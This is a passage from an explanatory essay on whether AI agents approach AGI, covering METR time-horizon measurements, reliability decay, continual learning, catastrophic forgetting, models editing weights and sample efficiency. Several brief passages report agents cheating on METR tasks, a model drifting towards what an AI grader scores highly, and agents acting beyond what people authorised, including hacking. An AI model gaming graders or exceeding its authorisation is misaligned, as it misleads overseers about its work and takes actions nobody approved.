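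2. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people took 1, 2 and 4 hours, the length is 2 hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. An agent makes six separate attempts at each task.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the task's length, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b),

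where t is the task's length, T is the 50% horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR (2026) estimated in January that GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in spring 2026, more than 270 times GPT-4's horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They attributed the growth mainly to better reasoning, tool use and reliability. According to Metavert, METR's fit for models since 2023 gives a doubling time of about 129 days.

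METR (2026) describes a model's horizon as the amount of serial human labour that the model can replace with a 50% success rate. A thousand one-hour problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for 16 hours, or that it can do anything a person can do in two days. The people METR timed were new to each task, so someone who already knew the project might have finished much sooner.

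### How reliability falls with length

A 50% chance of success is too low for much useful work, so it matters how much shorter the horizon is at higher success rates. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, again counted in human time. One reason to expect this is that a task consists of many steps, any of which could end the attempt. In the essay version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Ord compares the agent to a radioactive atom, whose chance of decaying is the same at every moment. The chance of completing a task of length t is

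S(t) = 2^(−t/T).

An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. If T is the 50% horizon, the task length for any success rate p is T × log₂(1/p). That is about a third of T at 80% and a seventieth at 99%, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a horizon of about five hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%.

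METR's data show a steeper drop. In the table below, the 50% and measured 80% horizons come from Metavert's reading of METR's data file, and the predictions come from applying Ord's formula to the 50% horizons.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 1.6 hours | 0.8 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 1.9 hours | 1.1 hours |
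| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 3.9 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 2.1 hours | 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 1.8 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours | 5.6 hours | 3.1 hours |

The measured 80% horizons are roughly four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizons, whereas Ord's model predicts a factor of three. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, which has two parameters, so the 80% figures also depend on METR's choice of formula.

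In February 2026 Ord accepted that the constant rate was probably wrong. As Ord explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution, which one can write as

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k).

When k is 1, this is Ord's original model. When k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is between a sixth and a seventh of the 50% horizon, which fits METR's data much better. The 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of the 50% horizon.

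For a given 50% horizon, a lower k raises the success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and reduces it on shorter ones. On a task four times as long as the horizon, an agent would succeed 6% of the time with a constant risk of failure and 20% of the time with a k of 0.6, while a person with the same horizon would succeed 31% of the time. On a task a tenth as long as the horizon, the rates would be 93%, 84% and 74%, respectively. So people apparently lose less reliability as tasks get longer, and Ord thinks this difference may be important.

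The falling risk may partly reflect differences between tasks. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If some tasks are nearly impossible for an agent and others are easy, its success rate will fall quickly at first and then level off, because it can still complete long tasks of the easy kind. In that case, many failures aren't random, so trying again won't help.

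Nobody knows the 99% horizon with any precision. The Weibull formula gives an estimate a twentieth as long as a formula like METR's does, and Hamilton found that the two formulas fit the data about equally well. To measure the horizon directly, METR would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### Why the latest readings are uncertain

Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, so the suite had few tasks that a very strong model could fail. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR also had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *How to game the METR plot* had already complained that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most for leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes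 could lengthen a model's horizon considerably.

Cheating made the estimates even harder to interpret. METR estimated about 11 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

METR released a new version of its task suite on 20 November 2026, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, a horizon of 17 hours in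 April would reach about 45 hours in September, when OpenAI released Astra, so the two figures are at least consistent.

### Work without a clear test

Most of the evidence for long horizons comes from tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that this makes them a very poor guide to real work. He points out, as METR itself acknowledges, that the tasks involve no other agents, seldom limit an agent's resources and seldom penalize mistakes. Kwa and colleagues also found that models performed much worse on messier tasks. A rise from minutes to many hours on the same kind of task is still a large improvement, so Witkin goes too far in doubting that the benchmark measures anything of substance. But he is right that the improvement need not carry over to other kinds of work.

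METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another METR experiment, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 when people did the work, mostly because many of their ideas failed. At that rate, $10,000 would buy about 4%. With up to $10,000 each, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 managed about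 1% and 1.5%, and two older models made no real progress. Agents often do better than people on a small budget, but in this test a larger budget helped them little.

Companies have begun to publish results on how agents perform in their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, from March to October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which suggests that their horizon at least roughly doubled in seven months. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

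In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws a more pessimistic conclusion from such data. He calculates that, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR timed people who were new to the work, while companies' estimates may assume an expert who knows the project. Naam accepts that this could explain up to a factor of ten, which still leaves a large difference. It would help to know how often OpenAI's researchers would succeed at the same tasks, because people also fail at some of the tasks they attempt.

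Agents can also pursue the wrong goal capably. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's latest model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, and that it often drifts from the assigned task towards whatever an AI grader would score highly. This is one reviewer's judgement, but one might expect this behaviour if training rewards a measurable result and the user's intention is harder to measure.

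### Whether agents still lack agency

Current systems have agency in the ordinary sense, since they choose actions, observe the results and change course. In 2026 some agents acted beyond what people had authorised, including in the hacking incidents The Indian Express mentions. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that they lack agency. Their autonomy is more limited, partly because people withhold it. A company may require approval for each important step because it fears what an agent might do, whether or not the agent could manage alone.

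The stricter definitions of AGI require agency. OpenAI's explicitly requires autonomy, and Hassabis's uses people as the standard, who can carry out projects that last for years. A system that never acts could still meet the definition that requires only generality.

Developers have now added agency to generative models, and the result isn't AGI by the stricter definitions. Those who consider agency the missing ingredient could reply that agents don't have enough of it, because they are still unreliable at real work. More reliable agents could do much more. But designing a useful evaluation requires judgement about what is worth measuring, as well as reliably completing many easy steps. An agent without that judgement could work for another week and produce more evaluations that nobody wants.

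The broader autonomy described in the 2022 post better captures what agents still lack, but it is more than one ingredient. The action loop, reinforcement learning and larger context windows supplied some of the properties on the list and did little for others. Agents can now pursue a goal through hundreds of steps, but an agent that has spent a week on a project normally begins the next one with its weights unchanged.

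## Learning after deployment

A video editor who has worked for a podcast for six months knows what its host likes and has picked up many small improvements that nobody wrote down. An AI model that has done the same job for six months still has the weights it started with. Many researchers think this is the biggest gap between current systems and AGI. They want continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge and skill during use without losing earlier knowledge.

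Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutton, made the best-known case for this candidate in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent more than 100 hours building tools from language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help him write. He rated their work five out of ten and found no way to teach them to do better. His argument has four steps:

1. People are useful mainly because they improve at their work, and less because of their raw intelligence.
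2. Models don't improve in this way, because whatever they pick up in a session disappears when it ends.
3. Prompts, written notes and reinforcement learning don't make up for this.
4. Models therefore can't replace most white-collar workers until they can learn on the job.

Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person, in any white-collar work.

### Patel's premises and the replies

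Zvi Mowshowitz answered the essay point by point in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He noted that employers spend heavily on training people, some of whom cost more than they produce for years, and that hardly anyone had put comparable effort into preparing a model for one job. He also reprinted a reply from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who doubted that a lack of learning was what held models back in most work. In mid-2025, models did worse at programming than people did, even when the people had only three hours, which leaves little time to learn on the job.

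Later progress supports Greenblatt, since the time horizons METR measures kept growing quickly without continual learning. But METR times people who are new to each task, so its results are weak evidence about the jobs Patel had in mind, in which experience matters.

Patel accepted that models improve within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its first few paragraphs were bad, but its suggestions became good after he rewrote them. None of this improvement carried over to the next session. Mowshowitz thought this was easy to fix by saving such exchanges and putting them in the context window next time. Greenblatt thought that some further training on examples would solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that companies just hadn't made this easy to do.

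Both fixes are plausible for something as stable as one person's writing style, but less so for a job that keeps changing, as Patel (2025) argued in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He described a dinner where a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that a working day contains a hundred such small tasks, so building a training programme for every one would cost more than it saved.

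Patel used an analogy to argue against prompts and notes. A teacher lets a student try the saxophone once, sends her away at the first mistake, and writes instructions for the next student, who must play from them. However good the instructions became, nobody would learn the saxophone. Mowshowitz was less sure, because a user can restart the same model as often as they like, give it millions of words of notes, and supply tools, which in the analogy could include a program that makes a robot play the saxophone. That might well get the music played, but it would still leave out anything the teacher couldn't put into words.

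Patel also doubted that reinforcement learning could solve the problem, since his human editors had never needed a specially built set of practice problems. Greenblatt thought people may learn in a way similar to reinforcement learning, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He thought models were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each experience, but that both were differences of degree and were shrinking.

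Commentators disagreed most sharply about how long AGI would take. Patel thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Mowshowitz expected a transformation even if progress stopped, because people would reorganise their work around what models could do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, saw a 50% chance of continual learning by the end of 2028, because he expected AI programmers to speed up the research. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thought somebody might suddenly find a trick that removed the limitation, as reinforcement learning on chains of thought had done for reasoning.

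Anthropic's leaders were more confident. In August 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that a satisfying solution would arrive in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that continual learning was a major obstacle.

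In June, Patel already expected a flawed early version of continual learning to come before one that matched people. But he thought a model that could learn on the job might quickly become superintelligent, because its many copies could pool what they learned. By December, he expected the gains to come more gradually. He compared continual learning to learning from examples in the context window, which GPT-3 did impressively in 2020 and which developers are still improving. He expected a company to release an early form in 2026 and thought reaching human level could take another five to ten years. He also expected pooling to bring diminishing returns, since the first thousand copies of an AI consultant might each learn a lot but the millionth would rarely see anything new.

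Patel also pointed to the companies' spending on large numbers of training exercises in which models practised using web browsers and spreadsheets. He argued that this would be a waste of money if models were about to learn such things on the job. One answer is that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepted this for browsers, but not for company-specific knowledge, which most jobs need.

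### Why new training erases old knowledge

Adjusting a model's weights while people use it could let it keep learning, but can also destroy what it already knows. Researchers call this problem catastrophic forgetting. It can occur even in a network with only two weights, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights start at 0.

1. Training first asks for an output of 2 when both inputs are 1. The two weights have the same effect on the output, so they rise together until each is 1.
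2. Training then asks for an output of 0 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Only w₁ affects this output, so training lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 1.
3. The network now gets the new example right, but for the old one it outputs 1 instead of 2.

The network could have learned both examples, because weights of 0 and 2 give the right output for each. Training on the two together would have produced those weights. Training on the new example alone didn't, because nothing in the second stage penalised errors on the old one. In a language model, the same weights help with chemistry, French and programming, so a change that improves one can damage the others.

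Researchers first saw this forgetting in small networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports that it still happens in modern language models. The brain seems to limit it by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus, in patterns that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly. Making models larger may not help, since *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as language models grow.

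Another reason to keep weights fixed is that if a model learned from every conversation, malicious users could teach it to be abusive to everyone else.

### Partial remedies

The surest way to prevent forgetting is to train on old and new material together. Companies update their models this way, but it is slow and expensive, and it produces one new model for everybody instead of one adapted to a particular office. Developers can make it cheaper by mixing in only a sample of the old material. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which companies do this weekly and then daily, using more and more data from the model's own work. Nightly updates might be frequent enough for many jobs if developers could make them reliable and private.

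A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If W is a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, the adapted model uses

W + BA,

where B is 4,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,000. The addition has 64,000 trainable weights, compared with 16 million in W, and a user can remove it to get the original model back. The small size limits both the damage and the benefit. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) summarises earlier findings that LoRA learns less than full retraining but also forgets less. Transformer likens it to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are fine for changing recipes but wouldn't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

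Long context windows avoid forgetting because the weights don't change, and some hold one or two million tokens. But they eventually fill up, and the harness then has to discard or summarise something. Patel found that after Claude Code summarised a session, it would often undo an optimisation that had taken a lot of work, because the summary left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggested recording such reasons as comments in the code, as human programmers do, which works if someone knows in advance which reasons will matter.

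Retrieval lets a model draw on much more material than fits in its context window. The harness keeps documents or notes in a database, searches it for each new request, and puts the most relevant passages in the context window. The memory features of products such as ChatGPT and Claude work roughly like this. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* stresses that these features don't change the model's weights. A user can delete a harmful or mistaken note, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad lesson from the weights. But retrieval only helps if the search finds the right note and the model can use it.

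Notes can still carry some skill from one task to another. *Continual Learning, Not Training* (2025) tested an agent on investigations of simulated computer break-ins. Over 98 tasks on one break-in, the average number of tokens it used fell from about 101,000 in the first 25 to 67,000 in the last 38, with little change in its success rate. Notes from those tasks also raised its accuracy on a different break-in from 28% to 41%, with no retraining. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) used a harness that turned feedback on each task into written rules. The success rates of two models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, rose as the rules accumulated and stayed flat without them. Tablan and colleagues work for a company that sells memory software, so an independent test would be useful. The results contradict the strongest form of Patel's premise, that written instructions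 can't produce learning, but they don't show whether notes could ever replace six months of practice.

### Methods that change the weights

Sutton thinks the field went wrong by separating learning from use. In Sequoia Capital's October 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that nobody used to need the term "continual learning" because all learning is continual. He and Javed, his former student, have founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience. Their main argument is the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be an approximation that needs updating. This is a good reason to doubt that any fixed set of weights could be enough forever. It doesn't support learning during use as strongly, since a developer could instead release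 a new model every few months. How often a system must learn depends on how fast the relevant part of the world changes.

A network that keeps training on new tasks can gradually become worse at learning anything new, a problem distinct from forgetting that researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues in Sutton's group at the University of Alberta gave a network a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Over time, some of its units stopped responding to any input, and many weights grew too large to adjust easily.

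The group's remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a few steps to ordinary training:

1. Estimate how useful each unit is, from how active it is and how strongly it affects the next layer.
2. At regular intervals, pick a very small share of the least useful units, leaving out any that are too new to judge.
3. Give each of these units new random incoming weights, and set its outgoing weights to zero so that the change doesn't disturb the network's output.
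4. Carry on training, so that the refreshed units can take on new work.

Networks trained in this way kept learning well throughout the series of tasks. But the method was designed to keep a network able to learn, and a network can learn the 2,000th task perfectly even if it has forgotten the first. Sutton says the ideas behind the method also make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". If so, the obvious next step is to demonstrate the cure in a large language model, which has a lot of knowledge to lose.

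Google researchers have tried letting different parts of a model learn at different speeds. Their Titans design adds a small memory network to the main model. As the model reads, the memory network adjusts its own weights, changing most when its predictions are badly wrong, while the main model's weights stay fixed. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) extends this to a range of speeds. One block of the network might update every few tokens, another every few thousand, and another hardly ever. The fast blocks can take in new material while the slow ones preserve older knowledge, much as the hippocampus and neocortex seem to. Hope, a model the researchers built this way, did better than comparable models at predicting text and finding facts in long documents. However, the models they tested had at most 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than leading systems have, and recalling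 a long document is much easier than learning a job.

Other researchers train a model to produce its own lessons. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues did this with SEAL, which they described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025):

1. The model reads a passage and writes notes on it, such as a list of things that follow from the text.
2. A harness trains a copy of the model on those notes, using LoRA.
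3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for notes that led to good answers.

The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone, and 47.0% after training on the notes that SEAL produced. This was slightly better than training on notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. The result makes sense, because people also remember material better if they work through its implications. But SEAL did not solve catastrophic forgetting. When the researchers taught the model a series of passages, it gradually got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

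### Whether a frozen model can learn how to learn

These methods would be unnecessary if a model with fixed weights could learn a new subject entirely in its context window. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that it can't, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). Imitation learning means training a model to reproduce another's behavior, such as by predicting human text. Byrnes imagines a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and reward, changing its weights a million times as it improves. Someone trains a transformer to predict the program's moves at every stage, then freezes it. To keep imitating the program, the transformer would have to reproduce the effects of further changes to the program's weights without changing its own. Byrnes considers this impossible in practice.

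In another thought experiment, Byrnes imagines a company that trains a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then puts several linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window. He predicts that the model would fail at hard questions that go beyond the books. The concepts build on each other; for example, understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices. For every token, the model has to work through the whole chain again in a limited number of layers. A person with the same books would need weeks, but the ideas would become familiar because her brain would change as she read.

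One commenter on the article replied that a model could write an explanation of matrices in terms suited to itself and build on it later, and that reinforcement learning could reward explanations that worked. Byrnes answered that these notes would only be another textbook, which the model would understand no better than the others. Another commenter thought Byrnes should have blamed the transformer instead of imitation, because a network with D layers can carry out at most about D steps of learning in one pass, whatever its weights. Reinforcement learning therefore wouldn't remove the limit either.

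In principle, the theorems on reasoning loops support the critics, because a transformer that writes enough intermediate steps can carry out any ordinary computation, including a learning algorithm. Byrnes accepts this but doubts that a model could do it in practice or with any understanding. The linear algebra experiment would be a good test, but he knew of nobody who had run it. A participant cited a published experiment in which a network seemed to outperform the learner it had imitated, but conceded that the network had probably seen the learner's later, better play.

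The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is some evidence against Byrnes's expectation that models would be poor at inventing and using concepts absent from their training. However, the proof started from a known technique, and mathematicians can't tell how new its ideas are until they understand it. Even if Byrnes is right about models with frozen weights, a developer could add a separate process that updates the weights, which he says he didn't mean to rule out. One recent example is Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a LoRA adapter for the main model. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, but it could supply some of what Patel wants.

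### Models that edit weights

In November 2026 two groups reported that language models could change weights directly, without the usual training procedure. In a 2 November blog post, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT described how GPT-6 Astra examined and altered much smaller models. It changed 0.016% of one model's weights, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The small model had often repeated itself endlessly, and Astra's edit stopped this. Astra could not improve another small model that rarely repeated itself this way. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, told Hindustan Times that Astra's ability probably came from training on reports of similar experiments by people.

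Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, then had a 27-billion-weight version of the open model Qwen3.5 edit itself. In each session, the model received its own graded answers to practice mathematics problems and wrote code to inspect and change its weights. It could run itself up to 20 times, for example to compare edited and unedited versions on the same problems. The software running the session then tested the edit on reserved problems, and the model chose whether to submit it. The researchers tested each submitted edit on 490 new problems, which the edited model answered eight times each.

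The unedited model got 57.2% of those answers right. In five of the first eight sessions, the model withdrew its edit or never found one worth keeping. The other three went as follows:

| Session | Edit | Gain on reserved problems | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised a timing setting in 7 layers | 2.5 points | 57.8% |
| 2 | Altered one pattern of activity in the last layer | 6.6 points | 61.3% |
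| 8 | Raised the timing setting slightly in 48 layers | 2.5 points | 63.8% |

The gain in session 1 could easily be chance, but the gains in the other two sessions are much too large for that. The gains don't accumulate across sessions, because every session began with the original weights. The accuracy of the model in use rose over time only because each new edit replaced a less successful one.

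Most of the benefit came from the model finishing more answers. The researchers stopped each answer at 16,384 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. The unedited model ran out of tokens on 33.6% of its answers, often because it was repeating a sentence, and the best edit reduced this to 26.1%. Among finished answers, about 86% were correct both before and after the edit (57.2 ÷ 66.4 and 63.8 ÷ 73.9), so there was no sign that the model had learned any mathematics.

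Fan and colleagues also overwrote part of one layer in a copy of the model with random noise, which left the copy unable to solve any problems. The original model found the fault, and its repair brought the copy back to 33% on a set of problems where the original scored 58.5%. The repair also changed 19 parts that were fine, and limiting it to the damaged part would have brought the copy to 55%. Versions of Qwen3.5 with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights couldn't improve or repair themselves, which suggests that larger models might do better than this one.

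Both experiments are closer to fixing a fault than to learning on the job. An office assistant has to retain thousands of specific facts and habits, and no single setting in 48 layers could hold them. But they show that a model can sometimes find a useful change to its weights by inspecting them, which few people would have expected in 2022.

### How much continual learning would add

Whether current systems lack continual learning depends partly on whether the notes in a harness count as part of the system. If they do, the system retains something, though less than a person would. One participant in the discussion under Byrnes's article suggested considering a whole line of models, since developers use one version's failures to train the next. ChatGPT as a product has learned from its mistakes in this way, but the changes come slowly and apply to all users at once, which doesn't help an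 employer who wants it to remember last Tuesday's meeting.

If AGI has to match everything people can do, it very likely requires continual learning. For example, after brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form new memories of events. His IQ stayed above average, but he needed other people's care for the rest of his life. Under OpenAI's definition, whether AGI needs continual learning depends on how much paid work a system could do with fixed weights and good notes. Some participants who disagreed with Byrnes thought that even AI research might need little new learning, because models already know the relevant fields so well.

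Molaison could also still learn some skills. He got better each day at tracing a shape in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising. Continual learning in AI may likewise consist of several abilities. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on new subjects, facts that had changed, and tasks that build on earlier ones. It concluded that each kind of change needs a different kind of update, some in the weights and some outside them. Reinforcement learning during use was best at taking in changed facts, but was sensitive to errors in the reward.

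That sensitivity is a serious problem for the idea that adding continual learning would be enough to produce AGI. A system that learns from experience has to distinguish its successes from its failures. An agent that mistakes a high score from an AI grader for good work would learn to get higher scores from the grader. Patel's point about pooling is the best argument on the other side, since a thousand copies working for a year would gather a thousand years of experience and might use it to fill many other gaps. But if the copies couldn't tell success from failure, they would accumulate mistakes on the same scale.

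Few supporters of this candidate claim that it is the only missing ingredient. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that AGI may be closer than people expect, but only if no other major obstacle appears. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. Patel, who defines AGI as the ability to completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, predicts that by 2030 companies will have made significant progress on continual learning and he will be listing other things that are still missing.

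A system that keeps learning after deployment could still learn too slowly. A video editor may change how she works after a single complaint from a show's host. A system that needed a thousand complaints to make the same change would be learning continually, but too slowly for any host to keep using it.

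## Learning from few examples

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A system that needs a thousand complaints before it changes its habits has poor sample efficiency. This is different from continual learning, which concerns whether lessons last, and a system can have either without the other. A network that uses continual backpropagation can keep learning indefinitely and still need many images for every new task. A language model can pick up a pattern from three examples in its context window but lose it when the session ends.

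People who consider sample efficiency the missing ingredient think that current models are highly skilled but poor at learning new skills from little data. A 13-year-old has heard or read perhaps 100 million words, while DeepMind's Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly 10,000 times as much.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that a test of skill can't measure a machine's intelligence, because developers can increase its skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying more training data. One of his examples is a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, with a good action for each. In a new situation, it copies the action from the most similar stored situation. With enough data from almost any game, such a program could play that game extremely well, but it would be useless at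 a different one, and more data from the first game wouldn't help.

High scores are better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have been good at learning it. Researchers once expected that a machine would need planning, learning and general reasoning to become a chess champion, because people use all of these to play. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 without them, and it could only play chess.

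Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from its practice. Roughly, each task contributes

value × skill × G / (P + E).

"Value" is how much people care about the task. The other three letters depend on the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough:

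- P, for priors, is the share of that program that the system's starting knowledge already accounts for.
- E, for experience, is the relevant new information the system receives in practice, divided by the program's length. If a slow learner has to receive the same information again, it counts again.
- G, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of the program that one can't work out from the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that handles the practice examples.

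Suppose the shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the system's starting knowledge covers 200 of them, and G is 0.5. A fast learner receives the other 800 bits once, so the fraction is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. A slow learner needs the same 800 bits six times, so the fraction is 0.5 / (0.2 + 4.8) = 0.1. Both end up equally skilled, but by Chollet's measure, the fast learner is five times as intelligent on this task. If a developer has already trained a system on nearly identical tasks, G is close to zero and so is the result, however well the system performs. A high score that took vast amounts of data is therefore weak evidence of intelligence by this measure.

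Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet offered the definition as a useful guide for research, not as the only valid one. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that efficient learning is everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one sign of intelligence. An employer might reasonably prefer an expert who learned slowly over 40 years to a brilliant beginner.

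### Why people might learn faster

In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental problem. He was trying to explain why models did so well on hard tests yet made strange mistakes in ordinary use. A model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when the user complained. Sutskever suspected that companies choose their reinforcement learning exercises partly with the tests in mind. If models also generalise poorly, they will do well on the tests but on little else.

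Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He thought models were like the first student, only more so, because companies collect every practice problem they can find and then generate more. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues is consistent with this view, since their models improved substantially on logic puzzles only when trained on them.

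The forum participant of 2022 who blamed the representation of knowledge had a different explanation for the same weakness, which was that people start with mental models they can take apart and recombine. Chollet gives a more precise version of this idea. Every learner has to make assumptions about its data, and he thinks people's innate assumptions are the source of their ability to learn. He relies on a theory from developmental psychology called Core Knowledge, which lists four kinds of innate assumption:

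- Objects hold together, continue to exist and affect each other by contact.
- Some objects are agents that pursue goals.
- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

Chollet thought developers should build these assumptions into general AI systems. Sutskever doubted that innate knowledge was the main explanation. He accepted that evolution had probably helped people a great deal with vision and movement, which their ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. He recalled that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his time at home. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are far too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He concluded that people may have a better way of learning.

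Sutskever thought a reliable sense of one's own progress might be part of how people learn from so few examples. A teenager learning to drive knows at once that she is driving badly, without anyone to score her, and is reasonably competent after about ten hours. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is a value function, which estimates how well things are going. But Sutskever expected value functions mainly to make training faster, and he declined to describe the deeper principle he had in mind, so outsiders can't assess it. He also acknowledged that human neurons might do more computation than people think, which would make the gap between people and models harder to close.

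His argument from mathematics is good evidence against detailed innate knowledge of mathematics, but weaker evidence against innate help in general, because mathematics may reuse much older abilities, such as keeping track of objects and following a sequence of steps. Evolution could also have produced the better way of learning. Chollet's definition allows for this, since he counts innate learning strategies as part of intelligence and treats only innate knowledge as a head start.

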